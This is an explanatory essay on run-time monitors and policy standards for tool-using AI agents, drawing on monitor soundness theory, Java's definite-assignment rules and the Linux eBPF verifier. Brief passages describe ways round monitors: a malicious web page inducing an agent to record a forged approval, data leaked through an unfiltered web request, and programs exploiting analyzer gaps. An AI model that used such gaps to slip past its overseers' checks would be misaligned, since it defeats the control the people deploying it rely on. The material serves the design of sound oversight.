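Alglave and Cousot prove that every run under the monitor obeys the policy if three conditions hold. The monitor must accept an event only if the event passes AcceptOK. Passing AcceptOK must imply that AllowedEvent permits the event. And the record of each event must agree with what the component that produced it really did. The first two conditions form a chain:

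monitor accepts ⇒ AcceptOK ⇒ AllowedEvent.

If a run breaks the policy, it contains an earliest step that AllowedEvent does not permit. The monitor must have accepted that step, since it happened, so the step passed AcceptOK. But then AllowedEvent permitted it, which is a contradiction. The condition on records is needed for this argument to apply to the actual payments. If the payment service recorded 40 when 60 had left the account, the monitor could approve a series of payments that exceeded the cap while the recorded total stayed within it.

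The policy covers only the steps that the system controls, those of its programs, language models and tools, so Oma may edit her form whenever she likes. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, had already refined Schneider's account by separating the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those that it can only observe, and working out when a policy is enforceable under that division. In Alglave and Cousot's version, a step outside the system's control can never break the policy, so the monitor has a chance to stop every violation. The guarantee therefore concerns the agent's conduct and not the state of the world. If a bank emptied the company's account by mistake, every run of the agent would still comply.

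A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy the theorem. Alglave and Cousot therefore ask when a monitor leaves permitted steps alone, a property known as transparency. They consider a monitor that always reaches a verdict, accepts only events that pass AcceptOK and rejects only events that fail it. It removes a permitted step exactly when that step fails AcceptOK. It follows that the monitor removes no permitted step if and only if

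AllowedEvent ⇒ AcceptOK

for every step under the system's control. This is the converse of the second link in the chain. If both implications hold, the monitor is exact. In the passport example the unrecorded edit breaks the converse, so the monitor is sound but not exact.

### Worlds that look the same

The theory has so far assumed that the monitor has access to the actual state of the world, so it could catch an unrecorded edit. A real monitor observes the world only through services, such as a log of edits, and many situations can produce the same observation.

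Suppose the app can lock a draft against changes by the user, and the monitor can observe only whether the draft is locked or open. The trace is the same in every case, with all four events in place and no recorded edit. Four worlds are possible:

| World | Observation | Marking the draft ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft unchanged, Oma has closed the app | locked | acceptable |
| 2. Draft unchanged, Oma is reading it | locked | acceptable |
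| 3. Draft unchanged, Oma could still edit it | open | acceptable |
| 4. Oma has edited a required field | open | not acceptable |

A monitor must give the same verdict whenever it has the same observation. That leaves four possible monitors, which accept always, never, only when the draft is locked, or only when it is open. Any monitor that accepts on "open" would let the step through in world 4, so the only sound monitors are the one that never accepts and the one that accepts only when the draft is locked. The second is better because it permits more.

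Alglave and Cousot show that such a best choice always exists. Let *R* be the set of worlds that the designers consider possible, obs(*w*) the observation that world *w* produces, and *K* the set of worlds in which the action passes AcceptOK. The most permissive sound monitor accepts an observation *o* if and only if

{*w* ∈ *R* : obs(*w*) = *o*} ⊆ *K*.

The conservative monitor groups possible worlds by observation and accepts a group only if the action is acceptable in every world in it. This is sound because the actual world belongs to the group that matches the observation. No sound monitor can permit more, because a monitor that accepts an observation when the action is unacceptable in some matching world would miss the unacceptable action in that world.

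The interval analyzer used the same kind of test, with an interval in place of the observation and the numbers in the interval in place of the worlds that match the observation. Both tests accept only if everything that fits the interval or observation is harmless.

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) states a principle that explains why soundness has this consequence. If a fact must be true whenever someone takes a certain action, that person must know the fact to take the action. The paper's example is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with good credit. The machine must know that the customer's credit is good, in the technical sense that this is true in every situation compatible with the machine's internal state. The principle applies to actions that depend only on the actor's own information, as a monitor's verdicts do. A sound monitor can therefore accept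 an action only if the action is acceptable in every world that matches the monitor's observation, not just in the actual one.

Because the monitor is sound, it refuses a step in world 3 that would have been fine. A better calculation would have removed the false alarm on program A, but no calculation can help in world 3, because the observation is the same as in world 4. An exact monitor exists if and only if no observation covers both an acceptable and an unacceptable world. To get one, the company would have to add a service that distinguishes world 3 from world 4, such as one that reports the draft's version number.

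Alglave and Cousot prove that a set of services is sufficient exactly when, for every pair of worlds that call for opposite verdicts, at least one service gives different readings between them. Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard in general. Even with complete tables of worlds and readings, deciding whether a given number of services is enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Finding the smallest set is easy in their own example because the service that observes edits is sufficient by itself.

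Information can also be lost before it reaches the monitor. The passport app might store a clear scan and a blurred one as the same thumbnail, which shows that a picture arrived but not whether the digits are readable. Alglave and Cousot show how to compute which distinctions a system may safely drop. Given a finite set of rules and a list of claims whose status must stay exact, there is a single coarsest way of merging items that preserves the status of every listed claim.

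### Adding a possible world

The verdicts also depend on which worlds the designers list. Suppose they add world 5, in which a clerk has changed the form through an office system that ignores the lock. The observation in world 5 is "locked" and the step is not acceptable, so the monitor must now reject on "locked" as well as "open", which means it accepts nothing.

Enlarging *R* can remove acceptances but never add any, because the action must be acceptable in each added world too. Designers who cannot work out exactly which worlds are possible can therefore include too many and keep the monitor sound. As with over-approximating the values of a variable, this causes false alarms but no misses. Leaving out a possible world is dangerous. If the clerk's office system exists and nobody listed world 5, the monitor will accept the step in that world.

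This change does not affect World 1, where the draft is intact, Oma has confirmed it and the agent proposes to mark it ready. However, the monitor now rejects the proposal, which it previously accepted. If a rejection were by definition a violation, the designers would have turned a correct action into a violation by thinking about what a clerk might do. On the behavioural view, they have only made their monitor more cautious, and the agent still has no violation on its record.

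### Truthful reasons for a refusal

A monitor usually gives a reason when it refuses, and the reason can be false even when the refusal is justified. When it observes "open", the monitor might report that Oma has edited the draft, which is true in world 4 and false in world 3. Alglave and Cousot count a reported reason as sound only if the check it names failed for the reason given. They prove that a monitor can accept soundly and give a sound reason for every rejection if and only if each observation it rejects has at least one reason that is true in all the worlds that produce that observation. "Open" does not meet this condition, because every check passes in world 3 and there is no failure to report.

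Even exact monitors can fall short of this standard. For example, an observation might be consistent with only two worlds, one in which Oma has edited the form and one in which she has replaced the picture. Rejecting is right in both. If the only reasons the monitor can give are "the form has changed" and "the picture has changed", neither is safe to report, because each is false in one of the worlds. A vaguer reason, "the draft has changed", would be true in both.

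Incomplete knowledge of the domain has a similar effect. If nobody can state the passport rules exactly, the application may supply a lower bound, which yields only justified conclusions, and an upper bound, which yields every justified conclusion. The monitor may treat a claim as established if it follows from the lower bound and its negation does not follow from the upper bound. If the claim fails this test, the monitor can withhold permission, but the failure does not show that the claim is wrong.

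A refusal can therefore mean several things, which a company's records should distinguish. The monitor may have lacked the information to accept the step, as in world 3. One of its checks may have failed even though the written policy permitted the step, as with the unrecorded edit. Or the policy may have forbidden the step, as with the recorded edit, so the agent attempted something it should not have. The alarm on program A is the same kind of refusal as in world 3. Its record should say that the analysis could not prove that spending stays within 100, since "agent tried to exceed the cap" would be false.

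### What the company has to supply

All these results depend on material that Alglave and Cousot leave to the application, including the facts and rules of the domain, the meaning of each message, the sources that support each claim, the people who may authorise a step, the set of possible worlds and the policy itself. Their tests do not supply this material. On eight prepared cases, the full set of checks admitted all three valid events and rejected all five invalid ones, while a check of permissions and record-keeping alone admitted four of the invalid ones. This confirms that the evidence checks catch errors that a permission check misses. But the cases were synthetic and no language model took part, so the results give no estimate of how often the monitor would raise false alarms in use.

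The policy is the most demanding item on the list. Schneider suggests testing a formal policy by deriving its consequences, trying it on scenarios or turning it into a prototype, and looking for results that conflict with what people meant. Such a test would turn up the unrecorded edit. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that developers mostly protect agents with rules, and that they write multi-step policies from scratch for each application in ordinary code, which is hard to audit or reuse. It proposes writing such policies in a temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on the order, timing and data of events, and checking them with MonPoly, an existing monitor for that logic. People can then read and dispute the policy without studying the monitor.

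Rules about payments and approvals can be written as formulas, but nobody has a comparable formula for "deal fairly with suppliers". A company can still adopt fairness as a behavioural policy and have people judge the cases, as courts do with broad legal standards. However, it cannot prove that its monitor is sound, because soundness is defined only relative to an exactly stated policy.

Forged records can also satisfy a policy about traces. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* points out that the more discriminating policies depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write into. Suppose a policy permits a payment once an approval is on record, and a malicious web page gets the agent to record a forged one. The payment complies if the policy is about recorded approvals, but if it is about approvals that a manager really gave, the payment is a violation that the monitor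 has missed. The company almost certainly meant real approvals, so a behavioural policy should refer to events in the world wherever it can, and the trace should count as further evidence.

A series of permitted steps may also produce a bad result. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that run-time monitors offer the best mix of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but that their guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. It finds that no current system reliably connects the safety of single actions with the safety of a whole task. AllowedEvent can depend on the entire past, so it can forbid a payment because of earlier ones. But it cannot require the agent to eventually order the right part, for the same reason that Schneider's monitor could not make the seller deliver.

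The list of possible worlds needs as much care as the policy, because the most permissive monitor accepts any observation that no listed world produces. This is easy to overlook in the monitor's formula, which requires only that every matching world be acceptable and so is satisfied when no world matches. For example, if the lock service broke down and returned "error", which the designers had not foreseen, the monitor would mark the draft ready. Rejecting every unforeseen observation avoids this, and makes no difference if the list is complete.

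Some cases will stay unresolved however careful the company is. If the monitor refused a step because it observed "open" and nobody kept a copy of the draft, people may never find out whether Oma had edited it. Under the behavioural view, the step was still either acceptable or not, but an auditor has no way to tell which. The accurate record is "refused, compliance unknown", and a regulator who asks for the number of violations will get a range. Anyone who finds that unsatisfactory has a reason to prefer a standard that gives an answer in every case, such as the result of running a named version of an analyzer on a stored program.

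## The view that a policy should be what a fixed analysis accepts

An auditor can apply the security officer's standard even when nobody recorded the facts. Suppose the policy lets agents submit only programs that version 3 of the company's analyzer accepts. The auditor, with a program's text and a copy of version 3, can check compliance years later without knowing what supplier A had in stock that day.

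Java, one of the most widely used programming languages, has had a rule of this kind since the 1990s. The rule's history gives good reasons for freezing an analysis and an example of what can go wrong.

### Java's rule on unset variables

A Java program can declare a local variable and give it a value later, so the program might try to read the variable before it has a value. To prevent this, Oracle's *Java Language Specification Third Edition* (2005) requires every compiler to carry out "a specific conservative flow analysis", which follows the routes that execution can take through the program. Wherever the program reads a local variable, the analysis must establish that the variable is "definitely assigned", meaning that it already has a value. Otherwise the compiler must reject the program. The word "specific" means that a compiler may not replace this analysis with a better one.

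Oracle's *Chapter 16. Definite Assignment*, the current version of these rules, includes an example that looks like this in simplified notation:

```
declare k
n = 5
if n > 2:  k = 3
print k
```

Since 5 is greater than 2, the program always sets k to 3 before printing it. Java's rule for "if" counts k as definitely assigned afterwards only if k is definitely assigned both after the instruction inside the "if" and after the test when the test is false. The instruction k = 3 meets the first condition. The second fails because the comparison doesn't assign k a value and k had none before. Every Java compiler must therefore reject the program, even though, as Oracle points out, a compiler could in principle work out that the assignment always happens.

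The analysis ignores the values of expressions unless they are constants. If the programmer writes "if 5 > 2" instead, the test can never be false, so the second condition holds automatically and the program passes. An interval analyzer would accept both versions, because it would record that n lies in [5, 5] and mark the false branch as ⊥, since no run reaches it. A compiler that used such an analysis would still have to report an error for the version with n.

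Another of Oracle's examples closely resembles the payment program. One version of the code tests a flag once, setting k to 3 if the flag is true and to 4 otherwise. Another tests the flag twice, first setting k to 3 if it is true, then to 4 if it is false. Both versions always give k a value, but the rules accept only the one with a single test. The payment program also has two tests in a row, and the company's monitor likewise accepts it if they are merged.

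In the edition for Java 17, Oracle lists four possible results for a variable after an instruction. The rules may prove that the variable has received a value, prove that it has not, prove neither, or prove both, which happens only when execution cannot continue past the instruction. After the "if" in the example with n, they prove neither. Java forbids any program for which this analysis cannot rule out reading an unset variable, so the compiler's error doesn't mean that the program would read one.

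### What a fixed standard offers

The preface to the first edition, which Oracle still keeps online, explains that the specification goes into such detail to ensure "that all implementations will accept the same programs". If every compiler used the best analysis its makers could build, one compiler might reject a program that another accepted, and careful programmers would have to test their programs on all of them.

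A company that judges agents has the same reason to name one version of the analyzer, and doing so is also fairer. Suppose two suppliers' agents submit identical programs to two of its offices, one of which has a newer analyzer. If the older analyzer rejects the program and the newer one accepts it, one supplier has a violation on its record and the other does not. Under a single named version, identical programs always get the same verdict. Programs that do the same thing but are written differently may still get different verdicts, as with the single and double tests. This difference is easier to defend if both agents could have found out beforehand which wording would pass.

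With Java they can, because the rules fill one chapter and a programmer can apply them by hand, as in the example with n. A programmer can also use them to dispute a verdict. In *compiler permits to assign value to blank final variable twice* (2001), a report to OpenJDK, the project that develops the main open-source version of Java, a tester quoted the relevant rule and showed that a trial version of the compiler broke it by letting a program assign two values to a variable that may receive only one. The tester could prove the compiler wrong because the written rules were the standard. If a company makes a piece of software its standard instead, the software's bugs become part of the policy.

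A frozen monitor can still be unpredictable. If the company froze a language model, with settings that removed all randomness, and used it to judge whether each program is safe, the model would always give the same verdict on the same text. But nobody could work out that verdict without running the model, and a trivial change of wording might reverse it for no reason anyone could state. The argument from predictability therefore supports short, explicit rules much more than it supports frozen monitors in general.

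A fixed standard also protects people from a vendor's upgrades. A new version may be faster but less precise on some programs, so a program that used to pass now fails. Java's example with n has had the same verdict since 2005, although program analysis has improved a great deal. Stable verdicts also make records comparable. If violations under version 3 fall from 40 one year to 10 the next, something about the submitted programs has changed. With a monitor that changes every month, the fall might be due to the upgrades. Where nobody supplies a fixed standard, people may improvise one, as developers do when they write for the oldest Linux verifier they have to support.

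### A program that the rules wrongly accepted

Freezing an analysis also freezes its mistakes. In OpenJDK's *JLS spec for DA is not conservative*, the compiler engineer Neal Gafter reported that the rules on definite assignment required compilers to accept a program that reads an unset variable. The report, numbered JDK-4713250, concerns a program with this structure:

```
depending on i:
  case 0:  declare j
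           j = 1
           define Local, a type of object that copies j when created
           leave
  case 1:  create a Local object and read its copy of j
```

If i is 1, execution jumps to case 1 and skips the assignment to j. The new object then copies j, which has no value. The rules allowed this because they required j to have a value only where the program defines Local, just after j = 1. But the program reads j when it creates a Local object, which it could do in case 1 because the name Local was still in scope there.

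The error was caught by Java's bytecode verifier, a separate check that examines a compiled program when a computer loads it. Gafter noted that version 1.4 of the compiler accepted the program and that the verifier then rejected it. The faulty rule therefore led to a confusing failure at loading time, but the program did not run with an unset variable.

Because of the fault, Gafter was not sure which clause of the specification would let compilers reject the program, although Jacks, an existing collection of compiler tests, required them to. In a separate report about the compiler, Gafter wrote that the problem was that the specification "allows this code". Another engineer complained to OpenJDK that the rules left compilers "forbidden to reject" a different program, even though it clearly contained the error that the analysis is meant to catch.

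The project corrected the specification for Java 5.0. According to Gafter's *Restrict scope of local classes in switch-block-group*, the fix was to stop a name like Local from carrying over from one case into the next. Oracle's *Chapter 6. Names* now contains this restriction, so the fix seems to be in the rules about names, not in the flow analysis. Gafter's *SwitchScope.java*, a compiler test, checks that the compiler now rejects a program of this type. The drawback is that the restriction also excludes programs that define a type in one case and use it in the next without reading any unset variable.

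Gafter could call the rules faulty because the specification also gives their purpose, which is that every possible path to a read must include an assignment. Java's maintainers need this behavioural policy to judge the rules, even though Java does not use it to judge individual programs. If a violation were simply whatever the rules reject, Gafter's program would have complied and there would have been nothing to correct. A company that adopts version 3 as its standard should keep the spending cap on file for the same reason. Otherwise, if an agent finds a way to spend 500 that version 3 accepts, the company will have no grounds for calling version 3 wrong.

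### How to amend a frozen standard

A fixed monitor needs a procedure for amendments, including someone with the authority to make them. OpenJDK's *changes of definite assignment rules* (1997) records a case where the project relied on rule changes before they were official. It had closed several complaints about the compiler by explaining that the specification would change. The testers then asked for an official version of the changes, because they could not update their conformance tests without one. In the company's case, an engineer's promise that version 3 will soon accept split orders shouldn't affect any verdict until a dated version 3.1 exists.

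The procedure also has to cover old verdicts. If version 3 accepted a program that later turned out to overspend, the agent complied with the policy in force at the time. The company can stop the program from running again without retroactively recording a violation. It will probably want an emergency power to do this before the amendment is ready. It will probably also want a second, independent check, such as a running total of payments, which would serve the same purpose as Java's verifier.

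Java's designers planned to issue few new versions of the language and expected compilers to support several at once. Supporting the old and new versions of a policy during a transition works well when an amendment only allows additional harmless programs, since old programs can stay under the old version. It is a bad idea when the amendment closes a gap, because agents could keep exploiting the gap while the old version remained valid.

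### Fixed rules for an agent's requests

Java's rules restrict which programs may run. A language designer can also restrict what programs are able to do, which leaves less for any analysis to check. McCann (2026) proposes this for AI agents in *The Two Boundaries*. McCann works at Mashin, a company that has built a system along these lines.

The argument starts from Rice's theorem, which rules out a monitor that is exact for every program. Sound monitors such as the interval analyzer remain possible, and McCann accepts that approximations can be useful even though they produce misses or false alarms. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for another design, but it does not show that conservative analysis fails.

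In McCann's design, a program can compute anything but has no instruction that acts on the outside world. To send an email or make a payment, it must produce a directive, a piece of data describing the action. A single checkpoint then checks things such as permissions and level of trust, and either performs the action or refuses. The checkpoint only has to decide whether the request has the permission it needs, not predict what the program will do, and a computer can always make that decision.

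McCann's example is an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web, with a filter on outgoing email. The agent could retrieve sensitive data and leak it by visiting a web address that contains the data. The email filter would never examine that request. McCann calls for "coterminous governance", which requires that every effect the system's language can express pass through the checkpoint, and that the language be able to express every computation the system is meant for. The web request would then reach the checkpoint, but the leak would be stopped only if the policy for web requests were able to detect it, and the definition of coterminous governance sets no standard for how good the policy must be.

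To show why partial coverage is not enough, McCann calculates that a monitor covering 99% of the routes to an effect would leave a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one of 100 actions escapes it. This assumes that the actions are independent, but most agents use the same few tools repeatedly. It also counts every uncovered action, though most may be harmless. The calculation matters less than the example of the web address, because an attacker needs only one uncovered route and will look for it.

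*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) turns the design into a small formal language. A request, now called an intent, consists of an action, a target, parameters and a context. The checkpoint applies a finite list of policy rules, each of which must always give an answer, and allows the request, denies it or refers it to a person. It also adds a record to a ledger. Each entry in the ledger contains a cryptographic fingerprint based on the previous entry, which makes later tampering detectable.

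McCann proves that no effect occurs unless the checkpoint has allowed and recorded it, that every request adds exactly one record, and that the checkpoint always reaches a decision. The proofs are short because the language has only one rule that carries out an effect, and that rule requires an "allow" verdict. The checkpoint always reaches a decision because McCann assumes that each policy rule gives an answer. As McCann acknowledges, this part is trivial, and the contribution is the design of a language in which every effect has to pass through such rules.

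The checkpoint can enforce the spending cap like the run-time monitor that keeps a running total, if the context includes the amount spent so far. Program A then finishes without a false alarm. For a policy such as fairness to suppliers, the company would have to substitute a rule about the contents of requests, which might again forbid harmless actions or permit harmful ones.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) provides the machine-checked part of the argument, using the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq). A flag starts as false and turns true when a governance check takes place, and a program is unsafe if it acts on the world while the flag is false. McCann proves that every program run through the checkpoint is safe in this sense. This property is weak on its own because the flag turns true whatever the result of the check and never turns back, so a single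 failed check at the start would make everything after it count as safe. The stronger protection comes from the design of the checkpoint, which places checks before every request. In this model, a refused program loops forever without doing anything, and a separate theorem confirms that a denied request has no effect.

All of this assumes that the running software matches the model and that no effect can occur by another route, such as a hardware fault or a compromised machine. McCann tested the first assumption by comparing the software with the formal specification on more than 70,000 random inputs. The 188th input exposed a bug in the handling of permissions that ordinary tests had missed. After the bug was fixed there were no disagreements, which is good evidence of a match but not a proof. Most existing agent systems would also need rebuilding, because their programs can act directly.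 Even a perfect checkpoint would enforce a bad policy, and it would let a harmful plan through if the policy permitted each step.

A company could use the ledger to see which past verdicts a policy amendment would change before adopting it. In a simulation, an agent handled 200 refund requests and produced 847 intents. The checkpoint allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. McCann then replayed the recorded intents with the refund limit raised from 500 to 1,000 dollars, and 89 of the denials became approvals. The replay works only if verdicts depend entirely on what the ledger holds. It also cannot show what the agent would have done next if the checkpoint had approved those refunds.

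### Harmless actions as violations

If a policy is whatever a fixed analysis accepts, some harmless actions count as violations. Program A could never have exceeded the cap, but the agent that submitted it is recorded as breaking the rules. The manager might object that this makes the record nearly useless, since a long list of violations could result from a reckless agent or a crude analyzer. It also seems unfair to hold an agent or its developers responsible for the analyzer's poor handling of arithmetic.

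The security officer can reply that legal rules often forbid more than the harm they target. Someone who drives at 70 on an empty road with a limit of 50 may endanger nobody but still breaks the law. Legislators set a number instead of writing "drive safely" because drivers can know in advance what it requires, the police can apply it to everyone alike, and it still binds a driver who misjudges the danger. An agent may also be wrong about whether its own program is harmless, so the company has good reason not to let the agent decide.

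A rule that employees must attach receipts to their expense claims is a closer comparison than a speed limit, which judges only behaviour and so gives two drivers who do the same thing the same verdict. An employee who paid 40 for a taxi but lost the receipt will not be reimbursed. The company has not found that the claim was false, so it would be wrong to record it as fraud. The record for program A should likewise show only a breach of the rule on submissions.

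How much harmless behavior a rule may forbid also depends on how hard the rule is to follow and what happens to those who break it. A Java programmer can easily fix the example with n by giving k a value when declaring it, and nobody treats a compiler error as misconduct. The company's rule would be much harder to defend if a supplier lost its contract over program A, or if the refused action were urgent, since excluding permitted outputs can itself do harm. The company can reduce the burden by making it a violation to run a program that version 3 rejects, but not to submit one. The agent could then submit program A and, after it is refused, rewrite it as a single payment split between the suppliers without having committed a violation.

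The reply is much weaker once the company has a better analyzer. If version 4 can prove that program A never spends more than 60, the security officer can no longer say that nobody is able to tell. The company would be enforcing a verdict to keep the standard the same, even though its own software can show that the verdict is unnecessary.

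## The view that a policy should follow the current version of the monitor

Once version 4 can prove that program A never spends more than 60, the company could retire version 3. Its policy would say that agents may submit only programs that the current analyzer accepts. Program A would comply from the day of the update, and nobody would have to amend the policy.

The Linux operating system has worked this way for over ten years. It lets users load small programs into its kernel, the part of the system that controls the whole machine. Companies use these eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) programs to spread network traffic over several servers, block attacks and watch for suspicious activity. A faulty program in the kernel could crash the machine or expose other people's data, so a static analyzer called the eBPF verifier has to accept each program before it can run. The verifier usually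 changes with each new kernel version.

### What the verifier tracks

An eBPF program keeps its working values in eleven registers. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* explains that the verifier records a type for each register. The type shows whether the register is unset, holds an ordinary number or holds a pointer, which is the address of a particular kind of memory, such as a network packet. If a program adds two pointers, the verifier treats the result as an ordinary number and rejects any later attempt to use it as an address. A table lookup returns a pointer that may be empty, so the program must check that it isn't empty before using it.

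The verifier tracks each number using five abstract domains at once. Four are intervals, which treat the value as signed or unsigned and as 32 or 64 bits long. The fifth records whether each bit is 0, 1 or unknown. For example, if a program reads one byte, from 0 to 255, and multiplies it by 14, the interval becomes [0, 3570] and the last bit is known to be 0, because 14 is even. Tests narrow the intervals, as they did for the payment loops. After the test "greater than 8", the value is at least 9 on one branch and at most 8 on the other.

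The verifier follows each path separately instead of joining the two branches afterwards. It skips the rest of a path only if it has already accepted, at the same instruction, a state that covers the current one. An analyzer of this kind would accept the company's original payment program, because it would keep track of whether supplier A had the part on each path. It would still reject program A, which has a single path with two payments in [0, 60]. Following paths separately can also take a lot of computation, since every test can double the number of paths. If the verifier reaches a million instructions, it stops and rejects the program.

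### Finding out by trying

*Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Gershuni, Amit and colleagues, 2019) reduces the verifier's purpose to three requirements on a program's behaviour: it must stay within its own memory, must not leak the kernel's data and must eventually stop. But no document sets out which programs the verifier will accept. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the only way to find out is to try loading the program. An eBPF programmer therefore has to treat the verifier's verdict as the rule, whereas a Java programmer can apply the rules on unset variables by hand.

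This arrangement has let the rule improve steadily. The verifier once let programs add only constants to a pointer, but it now also allows variables with known bounds. Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* reports that kernel version 5.2 raised the program length limit from 4,096 instructions to a million, and that version 5.3 first allowed loops with a fixed bound. If Linux had kept an early verifier as its standard, every program with a loop would still violate it.

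Some improvements concern a single kind of instruction. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, in *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, found that the verifier treated the result of a multiplication as unknown whenever one of the numbers might be negative. If a program takes a number from 0 to 15, subtracts 10 and multiplies by −5, the result lies between −25 and 50, but the verifier recorded no limits on it. The verifier might then reject a safe program that used the result to choose a position in memory. Shachnai and colleagues wrote a better rule, which Linux adopted in version 6.14, and used an automatic solver to show that it never gives a wider range than the old one.

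Program A's problem occurs in eBPF too. In November 2025 Hao Sun sent the kernel's developers a set of patches, *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, meant to get more safe programs accepted. During the discussion that followed, the developer Alexei Starovoitov looked through many of about 1,500 verifier failures and found that a lot of them were similar. In one pattern, a program moves some distance into a block of memory and then uses only the remaining space. The distance and the remaining space always add up to the size of the block, as x and 60 − x add up to 60, but separate intervals cannot record this. Sun replied that other failures also came from weak tracking of the relations between registers. If a future verifier tracks these relations, it will accept such programs without any change to their code.

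### Acceptance over eight kernel versions

At FOSDEM, a yearly conference on open-source software, Derri, Lawall and Lazri (2025), in *Performance evaluation of the Linux kernel eBPF verifier*, reported loading the same 144 programs into eight kernel versions:

| Kernel version | Accepted at first | Accepted after fixing the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 | 139 | 143 |
| 5.0 | 141 | 144 |
| 5.4 | 142 | 144 |
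| 5.11 | 141 | 144 |
| 5.15 | 141 | 144 |
| 6.2 | 143 | 144 |
| 6.8 | 143 | 144 |
| 6.10 | 143 | 144 |

Of the 19 rejections in the first attempts, 18 had causes unrelated to precision: the program called kernel functions that did not exist yet, the kernel was misconfigured, the loading tool passed the wrong version number, or a security setting called lockdown mode interfered. The other rejection came from version 4.19, which reached its complexity limit on a program that all later versions accepted.

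If anything the current system refuses counted as a violation, all 19 would count, including those that a different setting would have prevented. A company that adopts this policy should at least distinguish programs the analyzer rejected from programs that could not be loaded. Otherwise, a misconfigured server would raise its violation count.

The results are weak evidence of how much the gains in precision are worth. The programs came from a collection that Gershuni and colleagues had assembled from published projects, whose developers had already made the programs pass the verifier. They point out that projects don't publish the valid programs that the verifier rejected, so the collection lacks the programs that would benefit most from a better analysis. The results are better evidence that updates did not break old programs, because once the set-up was right, no later version of the verifier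 rejected a program that an earlier one had accepted.

### Updates that introduced misses

An update can also make a verifier accept programs it should reject. In *Verifying the Verifier*, Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues built Agni, a tool that looks for such errors. For each kind of instruction, Agni translates the verifier's source code into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether the real result can ever fall outside the calculated description. A single abstract step is sound if the real result always falls within that description.

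The condition is easy to get wrong. Shachnai and colleagues give the example of AND, an operation that compares two numbers by their binary digits and keeps a 1 only where both have one. Suppose the first number lies in [142, 145] and the second in [13, 15]. Trying every combination of the intervals' endpoints suggests that the result lies in [1, 14]. But 144 AND 13 is 0, and 143 AND 15 is 15, so an analyzer that used this method would leave out two possible values.

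Agni checked the verifier's tracking of values in 16 kernel versions from 4.14 to 5.19. It proved the tracking sound in the six versions from 5.13 onwards and found it unsound in the other 10. Nobody had reported 27 of the errors, though unrelated patches had since fixed them. For about 97% of the errors, Agni also generated a program of at most three instructions that computes a value the verifier's description leaves out. Such a program is not an attack by itself, but errors in this part of the verifier have led to several serious security holes.

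The number of errors did not decline steadily. Agni counts each combination of an instruction and an abstract domain that breaks the soundness condition. It found 30 in version 5.5, 99 in the first test release of version 5.7, 67 in the final release of 5.7, 62 in version 5.12 and none in 5.13. Someone who updated from 5.5 to 5.7 therefore got a verifier with more than twice as many of these errors.

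Even the proofs for the six sound versions depend on how the parts of the verifier interact. Six operations in version 5.19 were unsound when Agni checked them on every possible input. They caused no errors in practice because a shared step tidies up the descriptions after each instruction, which prevents the inputs that would trigger errors. A later change to that step could have exposed them. The Agni team returned to these operations in *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier*, and the kernel has since adopted a correction. Agni also covers only the verifier's tracking of values, and the solver could handle multiplication only with 8-digit numbers.

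Under a policy that follows the current version, a program that exploited one of these errors in version 5.12 broke no rule. Kernel developers still called the errors bugs and fixed them, because they judge the verifier by what programs can do to the kernel. They also did not rely on the verifier alone. Trail of Bits reports that most Linux distributions changed their default settings to stop ordinary users from loading programs after the discovery of several eBPF vulnerabilities that could give users extra privileges.

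### Repairs and promises

When Linux developers fix an error like this, the new verifier applies the fix to every program it checks. This avoids the risky transition period that comes with amending a frozen standard to close a gap, but only if everyone runs the new version.

Many computers don't run the current version of the kernel's BPF verifier, because companies often stay on one kernel for years and receive only selected fixes. *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) describes a 2025 meeting of kernel developers where Shung-Hsi Yu explained that some fixes cannot be carried over to older kernels, which is a problem because changes to the verifier often affect security. Daniel Xu counted at least 73 bug fixes between kernel versions 6.3 and 6.13 that touched only the verifier's main file. Xu was dealing with "a bunch" of different verifiers in production and hoped to get down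 to two or three. Xu proposed separating the verifier from the kernel so that it could be updated by itself, but many of the developers doubted that this would help.

"The current version" is therefore ambiguous unless the policy specifies whose version applies. If it doesn't, two offices with different versions could again judge the same program differently.

The documentation promises that future kernels will accept every program that earlier ones accepted. But Alden reports that new kernels "can and do break existing BPF programs", though the developers try to fix unintended breakages. The promise could never be absolute, because closing a gap means rejecting programs that were previously accepted. According to the *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h* (2026), one set of changes merged for Linux 7.3 in August 2026 lifted a restriction on storing pointers and added new grounds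 for rejection, such as writing through untrusted pointers.

The verifier can accidentally start rejecting a program it used to accept, even when every change makes its analysis more precise. It skips a path if a state it has already accepted covers the current one. A tighter description covers fewer states, so the verifier may have to follow more paths and could reach its limit.

### A second analyzer for the same programs

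Gershuni and colleagues built PREVAIL, another eBPF analyzer that makes different compromises. It joins the branches of a program where they meet, so its work does not multiply with every test, and it uses widening to handle loops. To recover some of the lost precision, it records bounds on the difference between two values, using a domain called Zone. This helps because eBPF programs constantly compare a position in a packet with the packet's end, and neither is known in advance. The analyzer failed on 64 of 192 programs with plain intervals, but on only one with Zone.

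They then searched the projects' histories for safe programs that developers had rewritten because the Linux verifier rejected them. They found nine, and PREVAIL accepted the original version of each. In one case, Linux had recognised a check on a packet's length written as "start + X > end" but not the same check with the condition reversed, "start + X <= end". In six further cases, developers had simplified a program because it exceeded Linux's complexity limit, and PREVAIL accepted those originals too.

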